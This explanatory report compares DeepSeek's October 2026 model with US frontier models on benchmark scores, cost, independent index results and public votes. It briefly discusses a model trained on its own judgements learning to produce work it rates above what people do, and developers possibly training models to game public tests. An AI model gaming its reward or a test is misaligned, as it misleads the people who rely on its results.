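# How DeepSeek's October 2026 model compared with US frontier models on benchmarks and cost

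## What did DeepSeek release in October 2026, and was it a preview?

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that develops large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 17 October 2026 it released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (the October model), an update of a model it had released about five weeks earlier. The update was not a preview of a new series. DeepSeek made it available immediately on its website, in its app and through its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. DeepSeek also published the model's weights for anyone to download.

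In a short announcement, DeepSeek (2026) claimed that the model scored higher on benchmarks, completed tasks faster and produced shorter outputs than the previous version. It called this a "Pareto improvement", meaning a change that makes something better in at least one respect and worse in none. The company said it had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its attempts at tasks, to make the model better at building whole software projects. Its demonstrations were a 3D model of the Forbidden City, a racing game that runs in a web browser, a recreation of the video game Portal 2, and a scene that runs from prehistory to the present.

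The press treated the release as an update too. The Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网) called it a new model version in *DeepSeek发布新模型 称成为新的最优性价比模型* (2026) and remarked that the main Chinese developers had gone nearly a month without a new frontier model. Bloomberg's report, which Deccan Chronicle ran as *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), used the word "updated" in its headline. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026) states most plainly that the release builds on the existing V4.1-Flash and does not start a separate family.

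The four digits at the end of the name are a date, month first. DeepSeek has numbered updates this way for years. For example, DeepSeek-V2.5-1210 came out on 10 December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1-0528 on 28 May 2025.

### The releases of 2026

DeepSeek's October model belongs to the Flash line of its V4 series, which is smaller, faster and cheaper than Pro, the other line. When DeepSeek (2026) introduced the series in April, V4-Flash had 284 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its output) and V4-Pro had 1.6 trillion.

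| Date in 2026 | Release | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | V4-Pro and V4-Flash (V4 Preview) | Preview versions |
| 31 July | V4-Flash | Official version, replacing the preview |
| 13 August | V4-Pro | Official version, replacing the preview |
| 21 August | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | Experimental version |
| 10 September | V4.1-Flash (the September model) | First model of a new architecture family |
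| 17 October | V4.1-Flash-1017 (the October model) | Update of the September model |

The official V4-Flash arrived a little after DeepSeek's mid-July target and without V4-Pro, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026). *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the official version scored 82.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 61.8 percent for the preview. V4-Pro followed two weeks later, when DeepSeek (2026) announced its general release with "major Agent upgrades". An agent here is a model that works through a job in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser.

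The September model then replaced much of this line-up. DeepSeek (2026) described it as the smallest member of a new family, able to process images as well as text. The company immediately retired V4-Flash and V4-Flash-Vision-Exp and redirected their requests to the new model. It also planned to phase out V4-Pro by sending its requests to the September model from 14 September, at that model's rates, until a V4.1-Pro was ready. Launch-day reports, including TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), accurately described the plan at the time.

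DeepSeek dropped the V4-Pro part of the plan before the planned date. Yotta Labs (2026), an AI infrastructure vendor, quotes DeepSeek's API documentation as saying that the company had "decided to continue providing API services for DeepSeek V4 Pro" after 14 September, with billing unchanged. V4-Pro stayed on sale under its own name, so accounts that say its customers have been using the September model since then are wrong.

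V4.1-Pro had not appeared by mid-November. DeepSeek's release list through 13 November has no entry for it, and the newest item is a set of app-related services for developers. On 8 November a post on the Chinese portal Ifeng, 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), reported that DeepSeek had begun testing V4.1-Pro on a limited share of traffic. The evidence came from one developer, a maintainer of the agent software LobeHub, who ran a private set of 50 tasks through the V4-Pro then on offer. It passed 32, compared with 24 for the August version. The increase suggests that something behind the V4-Pro name had changed, but 50 tasks are few, outsiders cannot inspect them, and DeepSeek had confirmed nothing. The post gave no release date, only hearsay that the launch would come within a week.

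### Where the word "preview" came from

A preview is a version that a developer lets the public use while still working on it. DW explained in April that preview versions would let DeepSeek take in feedback from real use before finalising V4. The October model's name and the model it was built on suggest that it was not a preview. DeepSeek has labelled unfinished releases before, using "Preview" in April and "Exp" for the experimental vision model in August. It gave the October model neither label, and the model it updated had already formally launched. Availability does not settle the question, because V4 Preview was also live on the website and the API from its first day, with weights to download.

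The word "preview" most likely came from coverage of DeepSeek's V4 release in April. The Korea Times' *China's DeepSeek releases long-awaited new AI model* quoted DeepSeek as saying that a "preview version" was available. An Associated Press report in Newsday mentioned "preview versions" and said users were waiting to see how V4 compared with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, reported DeepSeek's claim that V4 rivalled those three. A story about a DeepSeek "preview" that had nearly caught up with them therefore closely matches the April release, which was a different model from October's.

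Other DeepSeek releases that year could have added to the confusion, because the company often tests in public. On 31 July it offered the official V4-Flash through an API in "public beta", according to Liu (2026), *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, in the Global Times. The September model had two days of testing before its formal launch, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In the October announcement, DeepSeek advised users to install version 0.2.1-rc.1 or later of DeepSeek Harness, its own software for running agents. The "rc" means "release candidate", a version close to final, and it refers to Harness rather than the model.

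No trace of a separate October preview has turned up in DeepSeek's release list or elsewhere. The list is incomplete, since it goes straight from V4 Preview in April to V4-Pro in August and omits the official V4-Flash release of 31 July. But other sources documented that release. Caixin and the Global Times covered it at the time, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *DeepSeek’s New AI Model Is by Far the Cheapest of Well-Known Models* (2026) reported on its running costs three days later. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* offers it to cloud customers as the official release that supersedes the preview, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes the August model similarly.

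In late October, the names `deepseek-v5`, `deepseek-v5-open` and `deepseek-v5-next` appeared in the public code of DeepSeek Harness. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) traced them to automated tests, which check which models the software shows in its menu and when it prompts the user to upgrade. The tests contain no specifications, benchmark results or release schedule. Programmers routinely use invented names in such tests, so these are only weak evidence that DeepSeek has settled on the name V5, and no evidence of a release.

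### Terms used in the comparisons

Most claims about the October model rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so anyone can test different models on it and compare the results. Almost all the terms a reader needs appear in the caption of one chart in DeepSeek's October announcement, which plots "DeepSWE v1.1 Pass@1" against "cost per task", with a note that the company used the "mini-swe-v2 harness".

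DeepSWE is a software engineering benchmark, and Pass@1 is the share of its tasks that a model solves on a single attempt. The number of attempts can affect how models compare. In the LobeHub developer's test of V4-Pro, the two versions scored nearly the same when one success in several tries was enough, and a gap appeared only when a model had to succeed three times in a row.

A harness is the software that gives a language model tools and runs it through a task. The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, such as opening a file or running a program, and returns the results to the model. A model may do better in one harness than in another, particularly if its developer trained it for one of them, so a score reflects both the model and the harness. 刘 reported that DeepSeek gave its September model special training for different configurations of DeepSeek Harness.

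Cost per task is the average cost of running a model on one benchmark task. It depends on the provider's prices and on how much the model reads and writes. Providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a piece of a word, with separate rates for input and output. A model that costs half as much per token as another costs the same per task if it uses twice as many tokens, which is why DeepSeek advertised shorter outputs as a saving.

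Input has two prices, and the much lower one applies on a cache hit, when the provider has recently processed and stored the same text. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, explained that the discount matters especially for agents, because an agent working on one project rereads the same code, instructions and conversation history at every step, so most of its input may already be stored.

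Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model may generate before it answers. In August, DeepSeek offered V4-Pro with a low setting for simple tasks, a high setting for everyday agent work and a maximum setting for complex problems. Higher settings usually use more tokens and cost more, so one model can have several scores on the same benchmark, each with its own cost.

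The October model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, along with code and instructions for running it. DeepSeek calls the release open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact because the download doesn't include everything that went into making the model. Customers of closed models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can only send requests to servers run by the company or a partner.

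### The US models in the comparisons

A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so the comparison depends on the date. At the beginning of August, Axios compared V4-Flash with Claude Opus 4.8, which it counted among the industry's most capable systems, in *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026). Less than six weeks later, Franzen compared the September model with Claude Opus 5. The relevant US models come from three companies.

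OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sold GPT-5.6 in several versions. GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest, launched around 9 July. GPT-5.6 Sol was available by 10 September, when Franzen compared the September model's results with it. 刘 ranked GPT-5.6 Sol among the top closed models. The next generation includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The last two were on sale by 19 October, two days after DeepSeek's update.

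Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were both out before DeepSeek's October model. Fable 5 was in use by 3 August, when Asharq Al-Awsat reported a research firm's finding that V4-Flash was more than 100 times cheaper to run on benchmark tests. Opus 5 was available by 10 September.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was already available in April, when DeepSeek named it as the only model ahead of V4-Pro in world knowledge. In July Google added three models under its own "Flash" label, which put them in the same cheap, fast class as DeepSeek's Flash line. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 belong to a higher class, and DeepSeek chose to compare its small model with models of that class.

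## What did DeepSeek's own tests show?

In DeepSeek's own tests, the October model solved 77 percent of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 74 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Claude Opus 5 scored higher than the October model on seven of the 11 benchmarks DeepSeek reported, according to *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* (Riley, 2026).

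DeepSeek presented the results in two images, a table and a chart. The table compares the October model with the September model and four rivals: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The chart plots DeepSWE v1.1 scores against cost per task and includes three US models that the table leaves out: GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.

### The benchmark scores

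| Benchmark (percent) | October model | September model | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 77 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 | 67.5 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench | 60.5 | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.3 | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 | 12.6 | 37.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 42.6 | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 | 43.5 | 42.0 (text-only questions) |

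Riley reported the October DeepSWE score, and Rockweew (2026) reported the October AutomationBench score on the Brazilian technology site TecStudio. The other two October scores come from *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, vLLM's guide to running the model with its popular program for serving open-weight models. The remaining figures come from DeepSeek's model card for the September model, which AMAImedia's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-FP8-GGUF* reproduces. DeepSeek seems to have reused its September figures for the rivals in October, since Opus 5 has the same DeepSWE and AutomationBench scores in both months.

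The October model had the highest score of the six on DeepSWE and AutomationBench, beating Opus 5 by three points on DeepSWE and ten on AutomationBench. Rockweew also reports a score of 72.1 percent for it on ApexBench, compared with 65.8 percent for a rival that is probably Opus 5.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, the October model came second, 9.5 points behind Opus 5 and a little ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its weakest result was on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, where Opus 5 scored almost 14 points higher and GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored slightly higher.

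Rockweew wrote that the model promised better results than GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, but this is true only on certain benchmarks. The "GPT-5.5 Sol" in that article's headline should be "GPT-5.6 Sol".

The October model improved most over the September model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it gained 11.1 points. It gained just under six points each on Humanity's Last Exam and AutomationBench, and about three on DeepSWE. DeepSWE, the coding test in the headlines, therefore showed the smallest improvement of the four, and the September model had already beaten Opus 5 on it by 0.2 points.

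The improvements came from further training rather than a larger or redesigned model. According to vLLM's guide, the two versions have the same architecture and configuration and differ only in their weights. DeepSeek called the release a "minor update" in its model card.

The September model card covers more tests and gives an idea of where else Opus 5 was strong. DeepSeek listed scores for both the September model and Opus 5 on 15 benchmarks, and Opus 5 led on ten. TNW's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* drew attention to the same gaps at the time. These are some of the scores:

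| Benchmark (DeepSeek's September figures) | September model | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Agent's Last Exam | 31.8 | 28.6 | 26.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 63.9 | 63.6 | not listed |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 90.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| NL2Repo-Bench (writing whole code repositories) | 64.0 | 75.3 | 56.8 |
| ProgramBench (programming) | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
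| ExploitGym (cybersecurity) | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 |
| Chartography, with tools (visual tasks) | 78.9 | 84.0 | 79.9 |

DeepSeek ran all its tests at a reasoning effort of 100, the top of a scale that starts at 1. Its API has three settings, which vLLM's guide equates to 50, 75 and 100, so customers get the test conditions only if they choose the highest. They may not need to, because DeepSeek found that an effort of 60 to 80 preserved most of the accuracy while using well under half the tokens.

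### How DeepSWE v1.1 works

DeepSWE, a benchmark created by the company Datacurve, measures whether an agent can make a substantial change to real software without help. It has 113 tasks across 91 active open-source projects and five programming languages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Datacurve's task writers invented the changes themselves and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Many older coding benchmarks use bugs that a project's developers have already fixed in public, so a model may have seen the answer during training. Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, a talk for Datacurve, presented the benchmark as a test of whether an agent can do the work without a published solution to retrieve. This protection will probably weaken over time, because Datacurve now publishes the tasks, each with a reference solution.

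Each task starts with a copy of a project from a particular point in its history and a written instruction. Entrpi's *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog* puts the median instruction at 273 words. The median reference solution adds 612 lines of code, so the agent must fill in much of the design. Entrpi also lists a 90-minute time limit, two processor cores, 8 GB of memory, and no internet access. Some of these limits may belong to the original version of the benchmark.

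The agent then uses a harness called mini-SWE-agent to read the code, edit files and run commands until it decides the job is complete. Finally, it commits the changes, recording them in the project's version history. Only committed code counts, so a written explanation of what to change would earn nothing.

Next, Datacurve's software extracts the commits as a patch, a file that lists the lines to add and remove. It applies the patch to the project in a clean container, an isolated environment that the agent has never touched, and runs the tests there. Anything else the agent left behind, such as a temporary file or an altered setting, cannot affect the result. This is one difference between v1.1 and the original. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* describes v1.1 as a June 2026 revision of how the benchmark runs and grades the same tasks.

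The tests check what the finished software does, regardless of how the agent wrote it, so two quite different solutions can both pass. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE*, people wrote the tests by hand for each task, and the agent never sees them. The main score counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, with no partial credit, though the grading software also records the fraction of tests that succeeded.

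Testers repeat the whole benchmark because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The public leaderboard uses four runs, and its Pass@1 score is the share of all attempts that pass. Epoch AI notes that running out of time counts as a failure, while attempts that fail because of a fault in the provider's servers are excluded. In September DeepSeek made eight attempts at each task.

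The October model's 77 percent corresponds to about 87 of the 113 tasks on an average run, and Opus 5's 74 percent to about 84. With so few tasks, the standard error of a score near 77 percent could be as high as four points, so a different set of equally hard tasks could easily move the score by that much. The comparison is more reliable than that figure suggests because both models faced the same tasks, but a lead of about three tasks is still weak evidence that the October model is the better programmer.

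The score also depends on the harness. DeepSeek tested the September model on DeepSWE in eight configurations, and AMAImedia's copy of the model card lists scores from 65.5 percent in a harness called OpenCode to 74.2 percent in mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek used the highest score in its comparison with rivals, though the benchmark's official set-up does require mini-SWE-agent.

Meta had already reported a score higher than 77 percent for its own model, Muse Wonder. LLM Reference lists that score as 79 percent and dates the entry to 12 October, five days before DeepSeek's release.

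Outsiders can check DeepSeek's results more easily than those of a closed model. The October weights are public, and in September DeepSeek published step-by-step instructions for reproducing its DeepSWE scores and the code to run the benchmark in DeepSeek's own harness.

### The chart of score against cost

DeepSeek's chart uses the same DeepSWE scores and adds the average cost of a task. In the Chinese version of its announcement, DeepSeek wrote that the October model had reached a new "Pareto optimum" of performance and cost in several harnesses. This means that no other model in the comparison gives a higher score for the same money or the same score for less. The English version makes the weaker claim of a "Pareto improvement", which compares the model only with its predecessor.

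A model can meet that standard without having the highest score, because a higher-scoring model may cost more. The claim is also broader than the chart, which covers only one benchmark and one harness, mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek said the October model finished tasks sooner and with shorter outputs but, as Riley observed, did not say by how much.

The chart shows customers' bills, which are easy to confuse with the amount of computing a model needs. Rockweew, for example, wrote that the model beat its competitors while using much less computing. Bills also depend on the provider's prices, so a low bill could reflect an efficient model, a small profit margin or both.

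Three newer US models appear only in the chart, so the announcement compares the October model with them on just one coding test. DeepSeek's table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI's GPT-6 generation was already available and is included in the chart.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0 and the other tests

Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent can get work done through a command line, a text interface for controlling a computer. The paper *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes version 2.0, which has 89 tasks inspired by real work. Each task has its own environment, a solution written by a person, and tests that check whether the agent achieved the required result.

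Version 4.0 came out in August 2026 with 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The Terminal-Bench team made it by removing eight tasks from version 3.0 and fixing 19 others. Two of the eight had become too easy, meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them five times out of five. Models refused to do two others, two had public solutions, and two had problems that the team could not resolve. The team also gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which the leading models almost never reach.

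The October model's score of 42.3 percent means it solved about 28 of the 66 tasks, compared with about 34 for Opus 5, 26 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21 for the September model. The gain of seven tasks in five weeks is considerable, and it is more than twice the October model's gain on DeepSWE, which has many more tasks.

Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. The September model scored 90.6 percent on version 2.1 but 31.2 percent on version 4.0, because the newer tasks are much harder. The Terminal-Bench team now changes the first part of the version number when testers must rerun the models, and the second when they only need to regrade existing attempts. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, version 4.1 keeps the same 66 tasks as 4.0 but updates the scoring, so its scores may differ slightly from DeepSeek's.

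Some of DeepSeek's figures for rival models can be checked against scores published by the benchmarks' makers. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, DeepSeek listed 34.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the same score that the Terminal-Bench team published.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Without tools, a model must rely on its reasoning and what it learned in training. The September model scored 36.8 percent this way, and Opus 5 scored 56.3 percent. With tools, the September model scored 63.9 percent and Opus 5 scored 63.6 percent. This suggests that the smaller September model mainly lacked knowledge it could look up, a weakness that matters less to a customer whose agent can search the web.

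### Self-feedback and the showcase projects

DeepSeek used the term "wish-driven programming" for having the model build a whole project from a user's description of the result. The company credited its claimed progress in this to reinforcement learning with self-feedback, but gave no details of the method.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt at a task. Automated tests can supply it for many coding tasks, but a racing game is harder to judge. A test can confirm that the game starts and the car turns left, but not that the track looks good or the game is enjoyable.

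Self-feedback usually means that the model helps to judge its own work. It might run a finished game, examine screenshots and give the result a score that training would use as the reward. Or it might criticise its first version and revise it, and training would reward the revisions that turn out well. The October model can process images, so either method would be possible for visual projects. DeepSeek did not say which it used or how it checked the model's judgement. That check matters because a model trained on its own judgements can learn to produce work that it rates more highly than people do, and it will not correct faults that it cannot recognise.

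The September model's training was more conventional. According to AMAImedia's copy of the model card, DeepSeek first trained it on example answers and then used reinforcement learning. In a final stage, called on-policy distillation, the model produced its own answers and learned from another model's assessment of them. DeepSeek said it had not modified these methods and that the important changes were in the data, especially a large supply of automatically generated tasks for agents. Self-feedback may therefore be new in October. The announcement does not compare versions trained with and without it, so its contribution is unknown.

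DeepSeek showed short animations of its four demonstration projects, including the racing game and the Portal 2 recreation, as evidence of the new ability. In its Chinese announcement, DeepSeek says the model made them in DeepSeek Harness from relatively few prompts and little reference material, with very few rounds of interaction. This wording suggests more than one round, so a person may have corrected or redirected the model between rounds.

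The animations show that the model can produce several kinds of elaborate visual projects, including a game built in the widely used Godot game engine, but not how often it succeeds. DeepSeek may have chosen the best of many attempts, and its announcement doesn't include the prompts or show how the September model or a US rival did on them. A few seconds of animation also reveal little about the underlying code. A recreation of Portal 2 could look convincing in a clip but contain only one room, or crash when the player does something unexpected.

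The DeepSWE score cannot fill this gap, because its tasks involve changing existing software. NL2Repo-Bench is a closer match, because an agent must write an entire code repository from a written description. The September model scored 64.0 percent there, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 56.8 percent but behind Opus 5's 75.3 percent.

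## What did independent testers find?

In independent tests, the October model was among the best open-weight models but well behind the leading US ones. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests of AI models, gave it 32 points on the version of its Intelligence Index released on 27 October, compared with 58 for the top model, Claude Opus 5.5. The gap was much smaller in a public vote on web development, where the October model ranked above Claude Opus 5 and just below GPT-6 Sol.

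### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The index combines several benchmarks into one score. Version 5, the October version, has nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the weights:

| Category | Benchmark | What a model must do | Tasks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Complete linked tasks from long office projects | 91 | 15% |
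| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work across business software | 657 | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 100 | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 132 | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Get work done through a command line | 66 | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out research work through a command line | 70 | 15% |
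| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 40 | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Answer factual questions, or decline to | 3,000 | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level academic questions | 1,000 | 10% |

HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam. Benchmarks with private questions or answers make up 60 percent of the index, so it is harder for developers to train their models on the test.

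Artificial Analysis tests many models at several levels of reasoning effort and lists each level separately. It ran the October model at "max", the same setting it used for the leading Claude and GPT models. Gemini 4 Argon's result comes from its "high" setting. These were the main results on 27 October:

| Model | Developer | Index v5 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
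| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
| October model | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 32 |

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon came sixth. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored higher than the October model, so it ranked ninth at best. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the October model tied with GLM-5.3 for first place among models whose weights were available.

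Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Claude Opus 5, the Anthropic model in DeepSeek's own table. Even at low effort, Opus 5.5 scored 35, three points more than DeepSeek's October model at maximum effort.

### Why the same model scored 45 and then 32

The October model had scored 45 on the previous version of the index, v4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*. That page also ranks it "#2 / 121" for intelligence, but only among open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters.

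Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* lists the September model's score on v4.3 as 40, so the October update gained about five points. The comparison is slightly inexact because Artificial Analysis revised two of the ten component tests between v4.3 and v4.3.2.

The September model scored 40, ahead of the August version of V4-Pro, according to an Artificial Analysis post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). The September model has 552 billion parameters, about a third as many as V4-Pro. The result supports DeepSeek's statement at the September launch that tests by several parties had put the smaller model ahead. Franzen's report on that launch was more cautious about how the model compared with other companies' models, saying that early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price rather than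 a clear lead in intelligence.

The model was the same, so the fall from 45 to 32 came from changes to the index. Artificial Analysis had already changed the index twice in September. On 4 September, it added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removed a science test that had become too easy, and gave more weight to unpublished questions "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three days later, it added AutomationBench-AA and moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 (Artificial Analysis, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*).

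Version 5 was a larger change. It dropped three tests, including AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long texts on which the September model had scored 84 percent. It also added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science and replaced some older tests with harder versions. Other open-weight models fell behind too. The gap between the best of them and the overall leader grew from 3 to 12 points, even counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight before its release.

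A simple explanation is that version 5 gives more weight to science and difficult academic questions, where open-weight models are weaker. Another possible explanation is that developers had trained these models to do well on public tests, and the private tests exposed this, but the component scores give that idea little support. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the leaders most on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, which are both public, while the October model did comparatively well on FrontierCode 2.0, which is private.

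### Coding and science

FrontierCode 2.0 is the closest outside check on DeepSeek's coding claims. Cognition, an AI coding tools company, built it from 132 tasks in real open-source projects. It tests whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI agent's change. Artificial Analysis's method scores each change using automated tests and a language model that follows a marking guide, although 杨 (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that maintainers do the scoring. A change that fails any essential check scores zero.

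| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42 |
| October model | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.2 |

The October model had the highest score of any open-weight model. It beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon by about three tasks, although Argon was 18 points ahead on the whole index. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 24 more tasks than the October model.

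DeepSeek reported that the October model beat GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE v1.1, but the model scored 14 points below Astra on FrontierCode 2.0. Several differences could explain the reversal. Unlike DeepSWE, FrontierCode grades the quality of the change as well as whether the software works, and its tasks are private. Artificial Analysis also uses its own harness, Stirrup. The results do not show how much each difference matters, but they show that the DeepSWE lead does not extend to all software engineering.

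The October model did much worse on Terminal-Bench-Science, where it scored 13 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 percent, and even the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 20 percent. This test counts for 15 percent of the index, so the 46-point gap to Claude Opus 5.5 accounts for almost seven of the 26 points between the two models' index scores. The FrontierCode gap accounts for just under three more.

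### Results for the September model by component

Artificial Analysis gives a fuller breakdown in its comparison of the September model with Grok 4.5, a US model that SpaceXAI released in July. The comparison is useful because the two models had almost the same total on index v4.3, with 40 for the September model and 39 for Grok 4.5.

| Component of index v4.3 | September model | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
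| AA-Briefcase (rating) | 1424 | 1283 |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks (rating) | 1632 | 1430 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 69% | 58% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27% | 11% |
| AA-LCR v1.1, long texts | 84% | 79% |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 52% | 55% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 39% | 43% |
| GDP.pdf | 13% | 19% |
| CritPt, physics | 14% | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience (−100 to 100) | −5 | 25 |

The September model was ahead on all four tests of agent work and on long texts. It was behind on the other five tests, with by far the largest gap on AA-Omniscience, which measures factual reliability.

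Some of these results were also close to those of the best models in October. When version 5 came out, Gemini 4 Argon had the highest score on AutomationBench-AA at 78 percent, nine points above the September model's score. The gap was wider on GDP.pdf, where Meta's Muse Wonder Full led with 33 percent.

### Factual accuracy and hallucination

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. AA-Omniscience measures this by asking factual questions and allowing the model to decline. A correct answer adds to the score, a wrong answer subtracts from it, and declining has no effect. A model that scores zero has therefore given as many wrong answers as right ones.

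The September model scored −5, which means it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Argon 46 on the slightly revised v1.1, which lowered scores by about two points on average.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of the questions a model did not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In April the two V4 Preview models had rates of 94 and 96 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026). Their overall scores were −10 and −23, so the September model improved on both.

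Some US frontier models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Opus 5.5 still scored well despite its frequent guessing because it answered many more questions correctly.

The −5 is only a rough guide to the October model. DeepSeek designed the update to make the model better at building software, and it probably added little factual knowledge. But further training can make a model more or less likely to guess, so the October model's hallucination rate may have changed.

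### Arena's public votes

Arena is a website where people compare the work of anonymous models and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to rate the models with Elo, a rating system from chess. According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from a Chinese technology site, the ratings reflect users' preferences rather than absolute ability, and small differences between models count as ties. Arena has separate leaderboards for different kinds of work, whose scores are not comparable.

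The October model's best result was on Code Arena: WebDev, the leaderboard for building websites and web apps. On 19 October, its rating of 1670 was the highest of any open-weight model, as the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *夯爆！DeepSeek又拿下全球第一* (2026). GPT-6 Sol was 12 points ahead, so the headline's claim that DeepSeek had taken first place in the world was true only among open-weight models. Under the standard Elo formula, a 12-point lead means voters would prefer GPT-6 Sol in about 52 percent of direct comparisons.

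The October model also ranked above Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. DeepSeek's entry used maximum effort while Claude Opus 5's used "high", so the comparison may have favoured DeepSeek slightly. The result is still the strongest outside evidence that the October model could compete with US models on coding. But voters can judge how a web page looks more easily than they can notice faults in its code.

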